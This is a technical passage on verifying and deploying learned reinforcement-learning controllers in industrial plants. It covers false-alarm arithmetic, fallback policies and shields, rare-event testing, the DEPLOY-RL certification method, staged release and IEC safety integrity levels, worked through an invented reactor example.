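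The 10% and 20% are calibration settings, and Zhang does not report what share of critical states the switch missed in the test episodes. The fallback took over in three episodes out of four, so the optimiser handled much of the control. This is partly because the tests were difficult, with scenarios that included demand surges, lost solar power and falsified measurements.

Another of Zhang's comparisons supports using critic disagreement instead of a simpler measure of novelty. Standard novelty detectors recognised unusual days nearly as well as critic disagreement did, but the rank correlation between their scores and the reward lost on those days averaged between −0.16 and −0.22, compared with 0.61 for critic disagreement.

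### False alarms when critical states are rare

Suppose one minute in 100,000 is critical, and a detector catches 95% of critical minutes and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of the others. Over a year, or 525,600 minutes, it would catch about 5 critical minutes and raise about 526 false alarms.

| | Critical minutes | Other minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 5.0 | 526 |
| No alarm | 0.3 | 525,069 |

The detector catches about five critical minutes a year and raises about 526 false alarms. With sensitivity $q$, false alarm rate $f$ and share of critical minutes $p$, the chance that an alarm is real is

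$$P(\text{critical} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{qp}{qp + f(1-p)} = \frac{0.0000095}{0.0000095 + 0.00099999} \approx 0.9\%.$$

The false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 105,000 minutes for half of the alarms to be real. The much looser threshold $\kappa$ calculated earlier for the certain set puts about 1% of normal minutes outside the set, which would mean 14 false alarms a day. Zhang's largest ensemble, at a threshold that caught 95% of unusual days, also flagged 5.8% of normal days, or about 21 days a year.

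Requiring two alarms in a row reduces unnecessary switches to the fallback. False alarms cluster, because whatever triggers one at 12:00 is usually still there at 12:01. False pairs therefore occur more often than the roughly one every two years expected if false alarms were independent from minute to minute. The reactor can also heat up by 4 °C during the extra minute, so the switch would have to act at a lower temperature.

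Whether 526 false alarms a year are acceptable depends on what each one costs. Suppose each caught event saves a batch worth 200,000 dollars, for a total of about a million dollars a year. If the fallback is the existing controller and an hour under it loses 200 dollars of yield, the needless switches cost about 105,000 dollars a year, so the detector is well worth having. If every alarm instead shuts the plant down at a cost of 20,000 dollars, the false alarms cost 10.5 million dollars a year. In this example, the detector saves money only if a needless switch costs less than about a hundredth of what a caught event saves. A shutdown therefore needs a much more selective trigger than a mild fallback does.

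### Switching back and forth

The system also needs a rule for returning control to the learned policy. If control returned as soon as the temperature fell below 105.7 °C, a policy that runs the reaction hot would heat the vessel back up, and the two controllers could alternate for hours. Frequent switching wears out the valve and unsettles the process. A common remedy is to use two thresholds. The fallback might take over at 105.7 °C and hand back control only after the temperature has stayed below 100 °C for ten minutes.

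A *shield* replaces any action that could lead out of a verified safe set. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) note in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* that a shield that intervenes only at the last moment can make the system oscillate at the edge of the set or get stuck there. Their shield intervenes earlier, when the learned policy could leave the safe set within the next $N$ steps. The program then simulates further moves in a learned model, with the shield active, and picks the action that looks best in those simulations.

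Jin and colleagues prove that a system that starts in the safe set never breaks a safety constraint. They assume that the engineer already has a working safety controller and a model containing every transition that could occur. This safety model is separate from the learned model, whose errors can therefore reduce performance but not safety. Keeping the two separate is also a good principle for a plant, where a heat balance could check the actions that a learned model proposes.

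The tests used small grid mazes. When new obstacles blocked the learned route, an agent with a conventional shield stopped in front of them and stayed there. With a shield that looked one step ahead, the agent found a way round, on paths about 6% longer than the shortest. Looking two steps ahead shortened the paths slightly but raised the computing time per step by half. In another maze, a gate opened after three steps, so waiting was the best choice. A plant has far more states than a maze. Four variables with 100 levels each already give 100 million states, and Jin and colleagues acknowledge that a fine grid can make the method infeasible.

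*A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) limits how often the learned policy can regain control. The method stores the highest critic value recorded so far. The learned policy acts if the critic's value for the current state exceeds that record by a fixed amount $\nu$. It also acts occasionally at random, with a probability that shrinks over time. In all other cases, the fallback policy acts. The method needs no dynamics model.

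Their main theorem concerns reaching a goal, such as bringing the reactor to between 90 and 100 °C and keeping it there. If the fallback policy achieves this in the long run with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ from every starting state, and the critic's values have an upper limit, then the combination also achieves it with at least that probability, because the learned policy can act only a finite number of times. For example, if the critic's value starts at −50 and cannot exceed 0, and $\nu = 1$, it can set a new record at most 50 times. If the random probability starts at 1 and falls by 1% per step, it adds at most 100 learned actions on average. After the last learned action, the fallback policy chooses every action.

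That limit suits a task with an end, such as starting up a reactor, better than months of steady running, because 150 learned actions at one a minute last only two and a half hours. The theorem's assumption also fails in the reactor, because no fallback policy can recover it once it is above 112 °C. Malaniya and colleagues also state that the method does not prevent the system from violating constraints on the way to the goal. They report that in four simulated control tasks, the method can perform well while reaching the goal as often as the tests allowed.

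### Smooth transfer and handover to operators

A sudden change of controller can itself disturb a plant. Suppose the learned policy has deliberately held a vessel at 98 °C with the valve 40% open, while the reserve PID loop has a setpoint of 95 °C. The loop's integral term, which accumulates the uncorrected error, has grown the whole time. If it has reached 70% and the proportional term adds 5% per degree, or 15%, the loop would open the valve to 85% the moment it took over. To avoid the jump, the program can continually reset the integral term to the current valve opening minus the proportional term, which here is 40% − 15% = 25%. The loop then starts at 40% and lowers the temperature gradually.

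At 110 °C, a gradual transfer to the fallback policy would be a mistake because the valve has to open fully at once. An engineer should therefore provide a gradual transfer for doubtful situations and an immediate one for critical states.

Handing control to a person takes longer than either. An operator who needs six minutes to act needs the alarm at 100 °C, as calculated earlier, which is the upper end of normal operation. With about 105 false alarms for every real one, the operator might reasonably stop hurrying, so HSE's assumed failure rate of one in ten could be too optimistic. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) includes handover to a human among the fallbacks that earlier work naively assumed were always safe.

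A fast process needs an automatic fallback to stabilise it, whatever the law requires of human oversight. Once the process is stable, the operator can decide whether to continue, repair something or return to the learned policy. To inform that decision, the display should show which controller is active, what triggered the switch and how long the plant can stay in its present state.

### A fallback without the failed sensor

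Zhang's optimiser plans from the current measured state. If an attacker falsifies the voltage readings, the switch may detect something unusual and hand control to a fallback policy that uses the same false readings. A thermometer stuck at 97 °C would give the wrong temperature to both the reactor's learned policy and its PID loop.

Sinha and colleagues designed Fallback-Safe MPC for such cases. A neural network estimates a vehicle's position from camera images and may fail in unfamiliar conditions. The fallback policy may use only the other measurements, such as speed, which remain accurate but are not enough to work out the full state. It has to bring the vehicle into a *recovery set*, a region where a simple rule can keep it safe without the camera.

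Like the controller of Koller and colleagues, this one makes a task plan and an escape plan that share their first action, but here the escape plan leads to the recovery set using only the reliable measurements. If the camera system fails a moment later, the vehicle has already taken the first step of a valid escape plan and can carry out the rest. The controller performs somewhat worse in normal operation because it avoids places from which it could not escape without the camera system.

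The first theorem states that the vehicle stays within its limits both before and after the switch. It assumes known dynamics, bounded disturbances, a correct recovery set and a valid plan at the start, and the position error must stay within a chosen bound until the switch acts. The second theorem replaces this last condition with a calibrated alarm. An anomaly score measures how unusual the images are, and conformal calibration sets the alarm from $n$ recorded failures. The probability of staying within the limits for a whole run is then at least

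$$1 - \delta - \frac{1}{n+1} - d,$$

where $\delta$ is the chosen risk and $d$ measures how much conditions at the first failure differ between calibration and deployment. Only the first failure in each run counts, which avoids treating consecutive, similar images as independent evidence. With $\delta = 5\%$, 99 recorded failures and no change in conditions, the guarantee is 94%. For a total risk of one in 1,000, the method needs at least 1,000 recorded failures, or else the alarm sounds every time. Nobody can calculate $d$ for a plant whose future conditions are unknown, and the theorem sets no limit on false alarms.

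Sinha and colleagues tested the alarm on a simulated aircraft taxiing down a runway. The network had learned from 40,000 images taken on clear mornings, and the tests added rain, snow and darkness. They calibrated the alarm on 100 runs and tested it on 900. With a permitted risk of 10%, the aircraft never left the runway, and over 80% of the fallback's stops prevented a failure. The false alarm rate was close to zero even at a permitted risk of 5%. These results are strong for such a small calibration set, but the test conditions came from the same distribution as the calibration runs. The method also cannot return the system to normal operation after a fault.

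In the reactor, full cooling works without a temperature reading, so it can serve as a fallback when the thermometer fails, provided it starts early enough. Suppose the last reliable reading is one minute old and accurate to 1 °C. The vessel may have warmed by 4 °C since then and may warm by another 1.3 °C before the valve is open, so that reading must have been below 105.7 °C for the fallback to start in time. (This calculation subtracts the thermometer's error instead of the process noise used in the earlier sum. A cautious engineer would subtract both.) The learned policy should therefore keep readings below 105.7 °C even when every sensor seems to be working.

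### Why shutdown is not always safe

Braking to a stop is a sound fallback for an aircraft on the ground, but not for one in the air. In one drone simulation by Sinha and colleagues, the safe response to losing the camera during a landing was to fly away, and a conventional controller crashed. In another, the safe response was to land, but not on the busy road below. The drone came down on the road when its controller looked for an escape only after the failure. With their method, the drone slowed before the road and crossed only once it had a plan to reach the landing area on the far side. Both simulations assumed that the drone detected the failure perfectly.

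A chemical plant still contains energy and material after a shutdown. If the shutdown cut power to the reactor's coolant valve and the valve closed, the vessel could warm from 97 to 112 °C in under four minutes. The valve should therefore open when it loses power, and the coolant pump and stirrer need a power supply that stays on during the shutdown. If feed keeps flowing in, full cooling must not last too long, because unreacted material accumulates and can react all at once when the vessel warms again. On an electricity network, switching everything off protects the cables but cuts off every customer, including those who depend on medical equipment at home.

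For the invented reactor, the response could depend on what triggered the switch:

| Situation | Response |
|---|---|
| Networks disagree below 105.7 °C | existing controller, with a smooth transfer back to 95 °C |
| Vessel reaches 105.7 °C, or rollouts predict 112 °C | full cooling at once |
| Thermometer reading is implausible | full cooling and no more feed |
| Independent sensor reads 120 °C | the safety instrumented system trips the plant |

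The first trigger can be sensitive, because a needless switch reduces yield only slightly. Stopping the feed may spoil a batch, so the program should first compare the thermometer reading with the coolant's outlet temperature, provided this takes only seconds.

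## What evidence should come before deployment?

The reactor now has a learned policy, a filter that checks its actions and a fallback that can take over. Before anyone connects them to the valve, someone has to estimate how often the combination will fail. The most direct way is to run it and count failures, but dangerous failures should be so rare that this would take decades. Simulation and old records can reduce the time needed, but only to the extent that they match how the plant will behave in the future.

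### Thirty-four years without a failure

Suppose a system has the same probability $p$ of failing in each of $n$ independent trials. The chance of no failure at all is $(1-p)^n$. After a clean record, the 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which such a record would have had only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The middle step uses $\ln(1-p) \approx -p$, which is accurate when $p$ is small. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* traces this *rule of three* to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley and warns surgeons not to assume that a technique is safe because nothing has gone wrong yet.

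For a controller that runs continuously, the evidence is measured in hours of operation instead of trials. The lowest failure rate that HSE lets designers claim for an ordinary control system is one failure in 100,000 hours. To support that rate for a learned controller, the plant would have to run for 300,000 hours (34 years) without a failure. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives the same figure, and 460,000 hours for 99% confidence. Running ten reactors at once would cut the 34 years to 3.4, but only if the reactors were identical.

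The test is also hard to pass. A controller that fails once in 100,000 hours on average has a 5% chance of running for 300,000 hours without a failure, and one that fails a tenth as often still has a 26% chance of failing at least once. After a single failure, the test would have to continue to about 474,000 hours.

The rule assumes a constant failure rate, independent trials, a record that includes every failure, and future inputs that follow exactly the same distribution as past ones. Ladkin and Littlewood explain why a "similar" distribution isn't enough with the example of software that stops doing its normal job when a particular combination of inputs switches on its maintenance mode. If that combination never occurred at the old site but sometimes occurs at the new one, years of failure-free records don't help predict the resulting failures. They also mention software whose developers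 were sure it did not depend on GPS, but which soon stopped working properly when the assessors switched on a GPS jammer.

In the reactor, the failure rate rises as the cooling jacket gets dirtier, and each minute depends on the one before, so minutes can't be counted as independent trials. An engineer could count a whole batch as one trial, provided every batch starts from the same state. Ladkin and Littlewood accept this reasoning for software that resets between cycles.

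### Simulating faster than real time

A simulator can cover the hours much faster, especially for a slow process. The reactor needs one decision a minute, so 300,000 hours contain 18 million decisions. One computer can simulate them in five hours if each takes a millisecond. It needs almost six years if each takes ten seconds, which is about the fastest average for UPSi's filter on the drone.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concede that slow systems can benefit from accelerated testing but doubt that many will. Slow systems usually do more computing per decision, and somebody has to check whether each answer was right. Checking is a minor problem for the reactor, because a program only has to look for temperatures above 112 °C.

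A bigger problem is whether the simulator is accurate. The dynamics model used to train the policy can't serve as the simulator, because a policy that relied on the networks' shared error at 115 °C would pass every test. The simulator also has to produce disturbances as often as they occur in the real plant, and nobody knows how often the rare ones occur.

### Finding a failure and estimating its probability

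Most simulated hours are uneventful. *Importance sampling* therefore generates severe disturbances more often than they really occur and corrects for this afterwards. If $p(x)$ is the real probability density of a disturbance $x$, and $q(x)$ is the density in the simulation, then

$$P(\text{failure}) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\mathbf{1}[x \text{ causes a failure}]\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right].$$

Suppose the heat in a burst of hot feed follows a bell curve, and the vessel passes 112 °C when a burst is more than four standard deviations above average. The probability of this is 3.2 in 100,000. Estimating this probability with a standard error of 10% takes about 3.2 million ordinary simulations. If the program instead draws bursts from a bell curve centred four standard deviations above average, about half of the simulated bursts cause a failure, and 450 simulations give the same accuracy.

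If the dangerous disturbances are unknown, the program has to search for them. The *cross-entropy method* simulates a batch of runs, selects those that came closest to failing, shifts the sampling towards the disturbances in those runs, and repeats. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) extends the method to sequences of decisions.

These estimates can be badly wrong without any sign of it. Suppose that a burst more than 3.5 standard deviations colder than average is also dangerous, because it lets unreacted material build up. Such a burst has a probability of 23 in 100,000, which brings the total risk to 26 in 100,000. A program that samples around the hot bursts will practically never generate a cold one. It will report 3.2 in 100,000 with a standard error of 10%, when the true risk is eight times as high. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020)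 warns of such unnoticed underestimates in methods that treat the system as a black box. It proposes approximating the whole set of failures with a neural network, then searching that set for points to guide the sampling.

*Adaptive stress testing* searches for failures without estimating their total probability. A reinforcement-learning program controls the disturbances instead of the valve, and it receives the most reward for causing a failure with likely disturbances. Suppose the vessel fails when three successive bursts add up to six standard deviations. Three bursts of two standard deviations each are about 160,000 times as likely as one burst of six and two average ones, so the program should find the three moderate bursts. An engineer can then fix the cause. But the probability of failure is the sum over all the ways to fail, and this search returns only one of them. If it returns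 none, the policy may be safe, or the search may have missed a failure.

*Boundary search* looks for the conditions at which failures begin. For example, a reactor might cope with a valve delay of 20 seconds but fail with one of 60. If the outcome changes only once between those delays, six simulations are enough to locate the change to within a second, by halving the interval each time. Because the simulated points cluster around the boundary, the share of failures among them is not the plant's failure rate. To estimate that rate, an engineer also has to know how often each delay occurs in the plant.

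### What old records can show

Records come from the real plant and so avoid the simulator's errors. *Off-policy evaluation* uses them to estimate the return of a policy that has never run. One group of methods reweights the recorded sequences by how likely the new policy $\pi$ is to have taken the same actions as the old policy $\pi_b$:

$$\rho = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

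Suppose the new policy always picks an action that the old policy picked half of the time. Over ten one-minute steps, importance sampling gives a weight of 1,024 to each recorded sequence that matches the new policy and zero to the rest. About 98 of 100,000 ten-minute sequences would match, and probably none would if the sequences lasted 20 minutes.

Many plants have even less evidence in their records. A PID loop always gives the same output for the same measurements and history, so the records contain no other action to compare. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (2023) points out that taking random actions would provide that comparison but can be ethically or financially unacceptable where some actions are harmful. It instead assumes that outcomes vary smoothly, which gives a range of possible returns rather than a single figure. In the reactor, the smoothness assumption is least plausible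 at 112 °C.

*Direct methods* either fit a model to the records and run the new policy in it, or estimate the policy's long-run reward without a model. They give an estimate for any policy, but it is an extrapolation where the records contain none of the policy's actions. *Doubly robust* methods start from a direct estimate and correct it with the reweighted records. According to *Offline Policy Learning with Weight Clipping and Heaviside Composite Optimization* (2026), the variance of a doubly robust estimate grows in proportion to one over the old policy's probability of taking the new policy's action, which is a factor of 100 for an action that operators took 1% of the time.

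*Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Voloshin, Le and colleagues, 2019) compared 33 methods of estimating a new policy's performance from data recorded under an old one. It tested them in eight simulated environments, including a car climbing a hill and an Atari racing game. No method was consistently the best. Even the most successful of the methods it recommends came within 10% of the best result in only 30% of the conditions. Every method did worse with long horizons and large differences between the old and new policies. Newer methods may do better, but they can't make up for missing data.

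Operators also act for reasons that aren't in the records. Suppose an operator hears the coolant pump rattling and opens the valve as a precaution. Open valves then coincide with trouble in the records, so a policy that opens the valve less looks safer than it is. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (2020) calculates how strong such a hidden influence can be before a conclusion no longer holds. For the reactor, off-policy evaluation may help compare yields between 90 and 100 °C, but it can't estimate how often a new policy would cause a runaway, because the archive contains no runaways.

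### DEPLOY-RL: deploy, reject or abstain

In *DEPLOY-RL*, Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026) combine boundary search with conformal calibration to decide whether a finished policy may run. They tested the method on a digital twin of a papermaking line and on the Tennessee Eastman process, a public simulation of a chemical plant with 52 measured variables.

The decision to deploy starts from a *deployment contract*, which fixes the mix of operating conditions the policy must handle, the highest acceptable failure probability $\epsilon$ (5%), an error level $\alpha$ for the approval itself (10%) and a fallback controller. In the tests, 70% of the conditions were normal and 30% involved stress such as sensor noise, delay or drift.

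Each simulated run gets a score

$$f = 1 - \left(0.5\,v + 0.3\,c + 0.2\,\frac{t_{\text{rec}}}{H}\right),$$

where $v$ is the rate of limit violations, $c$ measures the worst 5% of outcomes, and $t_{\text{rec}}/H$ is the recovery time as a share of the run. A score below 0.8 is a failure. For example, a run with $v = 0.1$, $c = 0.2$ and a recovery time of a tenth of the run scores 0.87 and passes. Passing therefore doesn't mean that the plant never crossed a limit, and failing doesn't mean that anything broke.

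For each policy, the program searches for the conditions $x$ at which the score drops below the threshold $h = 0.8$. A Gaussian process predicts the score as $\mu(x)$ with uncertainty $\sigma(x)$, and the next simulation goes where

$$-|\mu(x)-h| + \beta\,\sigma(x) + \gamma\,w(x)$$

is largest. The first term favours points near the boundary and the second favours unfamiliar ones. In the third, $w$ is high for conditions that are common under the contract, because a boundary that the plant will hardly ever reach matters little to the decision. After scaling, the first term lies between −1 and 0, while the third can reach almost 10 late in the search. The program may then prefer common conditions to those near the boundary.

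A small neural network, the *certifier*, uses the search results to predict a risk $\hat p$ between 0 and 1. Calibration uses about 500 other policies. Fresh simulations under the contract give each one a label $y$, which is 1 if the policy fails in more than 5% of conditions and 0 otherwise. The calibration score is $\max(0,\,y-\hat p)$, so only unsafe policies can score above zero. With 500 policies, the margin $q$ is the 451st smallest score. The program deploys a policy if $\hat p + q \le 0.05$, rejects it if $\hat p > 0.05$, and otherwise abstains and leaves control to the fallback.

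Suppose 100 of the 500 policies are unsafe. The 400 safe ones score zero, so $q$ comes from the unsafe policy with the 51st-highest predicted risk. If that risk is 0.98, $q$ is 0.02 and the program deploys policies with a predicted risk of up to 0.03. If it is 0.90, $q$ is 0.10 and the program never deploys anything. The predicted risk must therefore measure confidence that a policy is unsafe. An accurate failure rate would not work, because an unsafe policy that fails in 8% of conditions would get a risk of 0.08 and a calibration score of 0.92.

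The results below are averages over the two plants. False approvals are the share of deployed policies that turn out to be unsafe. Coverage is the share of policies that get a definite answer, including a rejection.

| Method | False approvals | Coverage | False approvals at 85% coverage | Simulations in the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive stress testing | 9.2% | 81.4% | 8.8% | 280 |
| Deep ensemble | 8.6% | 79.8% | 8.2% | 320 |
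| Standard boundary search | not given | not given | 7.2% | 185 |
| DEPLOY-RL | 4.4% | 88.6% | 4.8% | 152 |

DEPLOY-RL had a false approval rate of 4.4%, compared with 8.6% for the best baseline. When the methods decided on the same share of policies, the gap narrowed to 4.8% against 7.2% for the closest competitor, a standard boundary search. DEPLOY-RL's rate rose slightly when it decided on fewer policies, which is odd but within the margin of error. Much of the benefit comes from the option to abstain, without which the false approval rate rose to 16.4%.

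Abstaining helps only if the fallback performs better than the controller it replaces. In the same tests, plain PID control had a failure rate of 22.3% and robust MPC, a cautious form of MPC, had 11.2%. The fallback was robust MPC with limits tightened by a further 15%, which presumably fails less often.

### What the guarantee covers

The theorem behind DEPLOY-RL limits a joint probability:

$$P(\text{deployed and unsafe}) \le \alpha = 10\%.$$

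A plant manager cares instead about the chance that an approved policy is unsafe. The theorem allows up to 12.5% of approved policies to be unsafe if the program approves 80% of all policies, and up to half if it approves 20%. If fewer than 10% of all policies are unsafe, approving every policy satisfies the bound. The reported 4.4% does refer to approved policies, but it is a measurement, not a guarantee.

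"Safe" also has a weak meaning here. A safe policy may fail in up to 5% of runs, and a papermaking run lasts eight hours, so under the contract's conditions it could fail about once a week, roughly 600 times as often as once in 100,000 hours. That may be tolerable for paper that is slightly too thick or too moist. Applying the method to the reactor's runaway would require a far smaller $\epsilon$ and far more simulations to check it.

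The theorem assumes that the new policy is *exchangeable* with the calibration policies, as if all were drawn at random from the same source. Jang and colleagues trained 18 configurations with 28 random seeds each, which they call a practical approximation. Policies from one configuration probably resemble each other, so the pool may be less varied than its size suggests. An engineer could test this by leaving out one configuration at a time, calibrating on the other 17 and counting the false approvals. Jang and colleagues report no such test, but when they applied a certifier from one plant to the other, false approvals rose to between 12% and 15%.

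Selection can also break the assumption. Suppose a company trains 50 policies and the program approves two unsafe ones. That is 4%, well within the bound. But the company will install the policy with the highest simulated return, not a random one. If the two unsafe policies earn the most because they run closest to the limits, it will install one of them.

Conditions in the plant may also differ from those in the contract. False approvals rose to 7.2% with a 10% mismatch and 19.4% with a 30% mismatch. If the program kept recalibrating, the rate at 30% was 9.2%, but recalibration requires someone to notice the change and reproduce it in the simulator.

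All these results, including the tests of mismatch, come from simulation. Jang and colleagues state that the guarantee holds only for the simulator, and they recommend checking the twin against the plant and running the policy in shadow mode before deployment.

### Release in stages

A staged release gives the policy more control as evidence accumulates.

| Stage | Who sets the valve | Can reveal | Cannot reveal |
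|---|---|---|---|
| Digital twin | the policy, in simulation | failures under rare combinations of faults | hazards missing from the twin |
| Shadow operation | the existing controller | bad sensor data, delays, false alarms | effects of the policy's own actions |
| Operator advice | the operator | odd recommendations, effects of accepted ones | effects of rejected ones |
| Limited authority | the policy, within narrow limits | how policy and plant interact near normal operation | behaviour outside those limits |
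| Closed loop | the policy, with filter and fallback | daily performance, near misses | very rare failures, for years |

The twin needs checking first. Jang and colleagues checked the papermaking twin against held-back production records, comparing each variable's distribution, its pattern over time and its response to a sudden change. These checks are a sensible minimum, but a reactor twin could pass all three at 95 °C and still be wrong at 115 °C. *Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems* (2017) finds that good simulation results can reduce the amount of real-world testing and poor ones should increase it.

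In shadow operation, the policy receives live measurements and a program records what it would have done. A month is enough to estimate a false alarm rate of one minute in 1,000, since about 43 such minutes should occur, but it isn't enough to judge the policy's actions. By the earlier cooling rule ($4-6v$ °C per minute), the vessel's temperature holds steady with the valve two-thirds open. If the policy always proposes an opening five percentage points smaller, the log shows a small, constant difference, because the existing controller keeps the vessel at 97 °C. If the policy controlled the valve and kept it at that smaller opening, the vessel would warm by 0.3 °C a minute and reach 103 °C after 20 minutes.

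Having the policy advise operators works best for decisions made about once an hour, such as a new setpoint, because nobody can review a valve setting every minute. This stage provides the first evidence of how the policy's actions affect the real plant, but that evidence is selective because operators tend to follow advice that looks reasonable and reject the rest. When the policy is then given limited authority, it acts by itself for the first time. Its limits should be absolute, such as a temperature between 93 and 98 °C, because limiting only the size of each change still allows a slow drift.

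How long should each stage last? By the rule of three, a month without a failure only supports a rate below one in ten days. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, ask a more modest question, namely how long the next stage may last if the risk of a mishap during it must stay below, say, 5%. Let $P$ be the probability, judged before operation starts, that the system has no dangerous design fault at all. Let $x$ be the chance that a faulty system would have survived the past period. The chance of a mishap in a future period $k$ times as long is then

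$$\frac{(1-P)\,(x - x^{1+k})}{P + (1-P)\,x}.$$

Because $x$ is unknown, Bishop and colleagues use the value that gives the highest risk. With $P = 0.9$ and $k = 5$, that risk is at most 6%. If a 5% risk is acceptable, a prior confidence of 82% justifies operating for as long again as the system has already run without failure. One failure-free month on the reactor would allow a second. If operation stayed failure-free, those two months would allow two more, and those four another four. With a prior confidence of 50%, a failure-free month justifies only six more days.

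This argument depends heavily on the prior confidence, which is difficult to justify for a neural network. Bishop and colleagues consider a real chance of zero faults plausible for very simple systems, such as a safety monitor in a controlled environment. In the reactor, the switch to full cooling could be that simple, but the learned policy is not. They also describe a version for systems with a very small failure probability. That version works only over short periods unless other evidence accumulates, and a single mishap invalidates either version.

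Near misses give evidence earlier than accidents do. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) argues that if near misses are much more common than accidents, developers who trace and fix their causes can gain confidence faster than losses occur. The reactor's operators could count how often the vessel exceeds 100 °C, the filter makes a large correction or the fallback takes over. A sudden pump failure produces no near misses, so it still needs simulation and a physical test of the fallback.

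### When an update needs new tests

Operating hours count as evidence only for the system that was running at the time. Retraining the policy changes that system, even if the new version scores better in every simulation. So does changing a filter threshold, replacing a sensor or using a different feedstock.

Evidence from an old version can count toward a new one if the new version is very likely to be at least as safe, but it counts for less than one might expect. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) describes a self-driving car whose old version has driven 69 million miles without a fatality. Assessors are 80% confident that the new version is safer. The new version still needs significantly more testing to show that it is 100 times safer than human drivers, because confidence that it is safer than the old version is weaker than direct confidence that it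 meets the target. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives a similar example in which the surroundings change. After 200 clean scenarios in the new conditions, the confidence is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old conditions raises it to about 90%, where it levels off.

How much of the earlier testing a release should repeat depends on what changed. A retrained policy may have different weak points, so it should face every failure that earlier searches found, as well as a new search. It should then run in shadow operation and under limited authority for some time. A change of feedstock or a cleaning of the jacket alters the plant, so engineers should first check whether the twin still matches it. A new screen layout for the operators needs no new simulations, but it does need a trial with them if they have to use it to take over control.

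Frequent retraining prevents evidence from accumulating. A policy that changes every week never has more than 168 hours of operation, which is only enough to support a failure rate below one in 56 hours. A year without changes would support a rate below one in about 2,900 hours. The parts that have to be most reliable, such as the temperature limit from the heat balance and the switch to full cooling, should therefore stay outside the retraining.

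## What do safety standards and laws require?

Safety standards assume that an ordinary controller will sometimes fail. Engineers estimate how often, work out what would happen next, and add separate protection until the remaining risk is tolerable. A learned policy can therefore run the reactor without meeting the requirements for a safety system, provided other equipment prevents an accident when the policy fails. The requirements become much harder to meet if the plant relies on the policy, or on its uncertainty estimates, for safety.

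Only some of these requirements are law. The EU AI Act binds companies directly. British law requires operators to assess and control their risks, and HSE regards the British edition of IEC 61511 as relevant good practice for safety instrumented systems. Inspectors use the standard as a benchmark, although it isn't law. In its *Discipline guidance*, HSE asks sites with older control systems to compare them with the standard and look for shortfalls. Guidance from cyber-security agencies is voluntary.

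### From a hazard to an integrity level

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2022), which publishes the main standards, defines functional safety as the part of overall safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to its inputs. The reactor's trip at 120 °C is part of functional safety because it has to respond correctly, whereas a thick vessel wall makes the reactor safer without responding to anything. IEC 61508 is the general standard for electrical and programmable safety systems. According to HSE's *Functional safety*, it is the basis for standards in particular industries, including IEC 61511 for process plants and IEC 62061 for machinery.

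Engineers start with a hazard analysis. They list what could go wrong and what could cause it, estimate how often it would happen and how bad it would be, and compare that risk with what they are willing to tolerate. They then divide the necessary risk reduction among *independent protection layers*, such as a relief valve and a trip. The share left to the safety instrumented system determines its *safety integrity level* (SIL). The ranges below follow Pepperl+Fuchs, a maker of industrial sensors, and *IEC 61508:2010*, an online summary of the standard.

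| Level | Chance of failing when needed (needed at most once a year) | Dangerous failures per hour (needed more often) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

For the invented reactor, suppose the company tolerates at most one burst vessel every 100,000 years, and the relief valve fails one time in 100. The existing controller lets a runaway begin once every ten years, while an early version of the learned policy lets one begin every year.

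| | Existing controller | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Runaways that begin, per year | 0.1 | 1 |
| Chance that the relief valve fails | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Highest tolerable chance that the trip fails | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Level the trip needs | SIL 1 | SIL 2 |

The learned policy raises the requirement on the trip by one level, even if every trip works. If the company installed the policy and kept the old trip, it would expect a burst vessel once in 10,000 years, ten times as often as it tolerates. If the policy started three runaways a year, engineers could no longer treat the trip as rarely needed and would have to judge it by its failures per hour.

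HSE defines the safety instrumented system to include everything the safety function needs, not just the sensor and computer. It notes that active measures such as injecting an inhibitor depend heavily on utilities. If the reactor's injection pump needs electricity, its power supply has to be as reliable as the trip.

### How much credit can a controller earn?

HSE considers a controller safety-related, and requires it to meet the standards for safety systems, if designers need a failure rate below the usual limit of one in 100,000 hours to show that the risk is tolerable. A vendor who advertises a learned controller with one dangerous failure in a million hours is therefore making a SIL 1 claim. By the rule of three, supporting that claim would take about 340 years of failure-free running.

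The fallback policy and the safety filter exist to reduce risk. In a podcast on IEC 61511, Ed Marszal, president of the safety consultancy Kenexis, explains that such functions can be credited with a risk reduction factor of at most 10 when they run in the ordinary control system, which means that they may fail one time in ten. They must also be designed for the specific hazard, independent of whatever started the problem, secure against tampering, and covered by tests and by controls on changes.

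Marszal's example is a fired heater, in which liquid flows through tubes inside a furnace. If the flow stops, the tubes can overheat and burst. A safety trip puts out the flame, but restarting takes a long time because the operators must first purge the furnace. Many companies therefore delay the trip and let the control system turn the flame down to a minimum, which keeps the tubes intact until the flow returns. Like the reactor's fallback policy, this keeps the plant available and the trip in reserve. The company can claim a risk reduction of up to a factor of 10 for turning down the flame.

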